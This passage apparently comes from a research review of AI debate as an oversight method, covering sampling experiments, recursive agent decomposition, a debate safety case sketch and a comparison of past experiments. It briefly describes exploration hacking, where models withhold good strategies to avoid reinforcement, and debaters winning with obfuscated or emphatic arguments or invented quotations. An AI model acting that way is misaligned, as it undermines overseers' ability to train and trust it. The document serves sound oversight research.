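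In a version of the experiment without a critic, the researchers told the solver to write in numbered steps of limited length. Its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. With no critic to use the numbers, this result doesn't show whether labels help a model find a step, but it is another reason to have a program add the numbers afterwards.

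#### Sampling instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied how debate might shape training without training a model. For each of 28 questions about programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved the accuracy of the selected solutions. Adding rebuttals helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the solver more reasoning tokens worked better than debate. The researchers think the proofs depended more on serial reasoning.

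The debaters could not reason privately, which made location queries difficult. A critic would name several supposed flaws and retract them before it reached a real one, and by then the judge distrusted it. This is the clearest case in these debate experiments of a model having to say where an error was before it could work that out. Letting the critic reason first would probably fix this on problems of this size.

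Cost limited the debates to three turns, which took about 52,500 calls and $500 per question. A fourth turn, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, would add a million calls and nearly $10,000 at the same price per call. The expense comes from sampling every branch, and a debate that followed only one would be far cheaper. The group says it is particularly interested in protocols that split a problem into simpler subclaims, but left them for future work.

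### Recursive calls and long chains

Experiments with recursive agents go deeper than the debates, though most measure performance rather than oversight. They also show that splitting a task can do serious harm. *DAR* (2026) tested models on applying written rules, either directly or with a main model that could call copies of itself up to 50 times.

| Task | GPT-5.1 directly | GPT-5.1 with recursive calls |
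|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.3% | 12.5% |
| SARA-Numeric | 69.2% | 11.4% |
| SARA-Binary | 70.0% | 68.3% |

The scores are not enough to identify the cause. The model may have lost intermediate results between calls, had trouble returning an answer in the required form, or both. The binary task can hide errors because a guess is right about half the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists lost context among the known dangers of decomposition and describes which tasks can be usefully split as an open question.

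Zhang and colleagues trained a small recursive language model to pick out one of two matching requests in conversations of 64,000 tokens. The improvement carried over to conversations of a million tokens with eight matching requests. The model could search the text with code, so it didn't have to find positions by attention alone. Still, the result is direct evidence that a model can learn a lookup method on short texts and use it on much longer ones.

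Models don't always use fresh contexts when they can. In their later experiments on harnesses (the software around a model), Zhang and colleagues chained four tasks so that each correct answer unlocked the next. By default, the models worked through all four in one growing context. A designer who relies on fresh contexts may therefore have to enforce them. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained models to delegate, mainly on subtasks that resembled smaller versions of the original task. The paper concludes by calling for benchmarks with much longer tasks and notes that real work often requires delegating different kinds of subtask, such as verification or debugging.

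Meyerson and colleagues' million-move Tower of Hanoi run is the strongest evidence that long chains of state are manageable. In their preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the puzzle grew. But every call received the current state, so none had to find an earlier step. The run also did not test a weak verifier against a dishonest opponent.

### What the debate safety case requires

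A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. In their 2025 sketch, Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider an agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The argument rests on four claims:

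1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. The error rate stays low during use because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim requires that a pair of good debaters can exist within realistic limits on computation, and that training can find them. It also requires that the models don't hold back good strategies to stop training from reinforcing them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. The second claim requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat and human judgements without large systematic errors.

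Buhl and colleagues list five areas for further research: better protocols, empirical testing, exploration hacking, high-stakes uses, and the step from honesty to alignment. The list doesn't name state tracking or length generalization, though both bear on the first claim. The sketch requires the estimator to need at most polynomially more computation than the prover. That limits the total work, but it doesn't establish that a transformer can do the work in sequence or find the right place in its own notes.

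The third claim partly addresses length generalization. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the models regularly retrain on the results, so they would train on runs as long as those in actual use. But the rewards come from debates about those same long runs, so if the debaters lose track of a run, the model will learn from wrong verdicts.

The sketch also includes questions that would require these skills. To answer "is this the right next action for answering this research question?", a debater must know what the agent has already done, so the question contains a state query. The question of whether the paper contains untrue claims becomes a location query once a debater says yes. Frontier judges mostly failed at such queries on the long agent runs described in the introduction.

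### Have the limits mattered in practice?

The table compares the main experiments. "Splitting" means replacing a question with smaller ones, so additional rounds on the same question don't count.

| Experiment | Splitting | How steps were addressed | Where the state was kept | Trouble with state or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Three levels | Chunks cut by a program | Earlier summaries | Missing context |
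| Khan and colleagues | None | Checked quotations | The story, in the debaters' context | None apparent |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | None | Checked quotations where there was an article | The debaters' context | None apparent |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Free text | The judge's own reasoning | Skipped checks |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | None | Free text | The written solution | Copying mistakes, invented quotations |
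| Arcadia Alignment | None | Free text | The written solution | Critics named flaws before finding one |
| Meyerson and colleagues | One call per move | Not needed | The prompt | One move took 18 rounds of voting |

The debate experiments mostly avoided hard state and position queries. None of them narrowed a dispute to a smaller claim, the stories were short, and the judge could read every argument. Buhl and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that most earlier experiments had used simple protocols with "low recursive depth". The decomposition experiments fit this description less well because the novels and the Tower of Hanoi run were long, but programs and prompts supplied the position and much of the state.

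One reading is that the limits have not mattered in practice. A single critique gave most of the benefit in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The most serious failures had other causes, such as critics winning with long or emphatic arguments, or people making obfuscated arguments in debates about physics problems. When tasks were long, ordinary tools such as chunking and text search handled much of the difficulty. On this view, a designer should worry first about judges that are easy to fool.

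The other reading is that no debate experiment has gone deep enough to reach the limits. One critique may be enough when the judge can read the whole answer, but debate is meant for work that the judge can't read in full. Even on single programs and mathematics problems, difficulties arose when the critic or the judge had no room to write out its reasoning. A longer transcript would be harder for both.

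The first reading is right about the tasks tested so far, and the second is the safer assumption for long agent runs. A fairly cheap experiment could show how much the limits matter. Researchers could run halving debates over transcripts of 16, 128 and 1,024 steps, which take four, seven and ten rounds. The verifier would read only the disputed entries. In one version, the debaters would track the state themselves and count unlabelled steps. In the other, a program would supply the step labels and the state. If longer transcripts lowered the honest side's win rate only in the first version, the likely cause would be difficulty tracking state and position.
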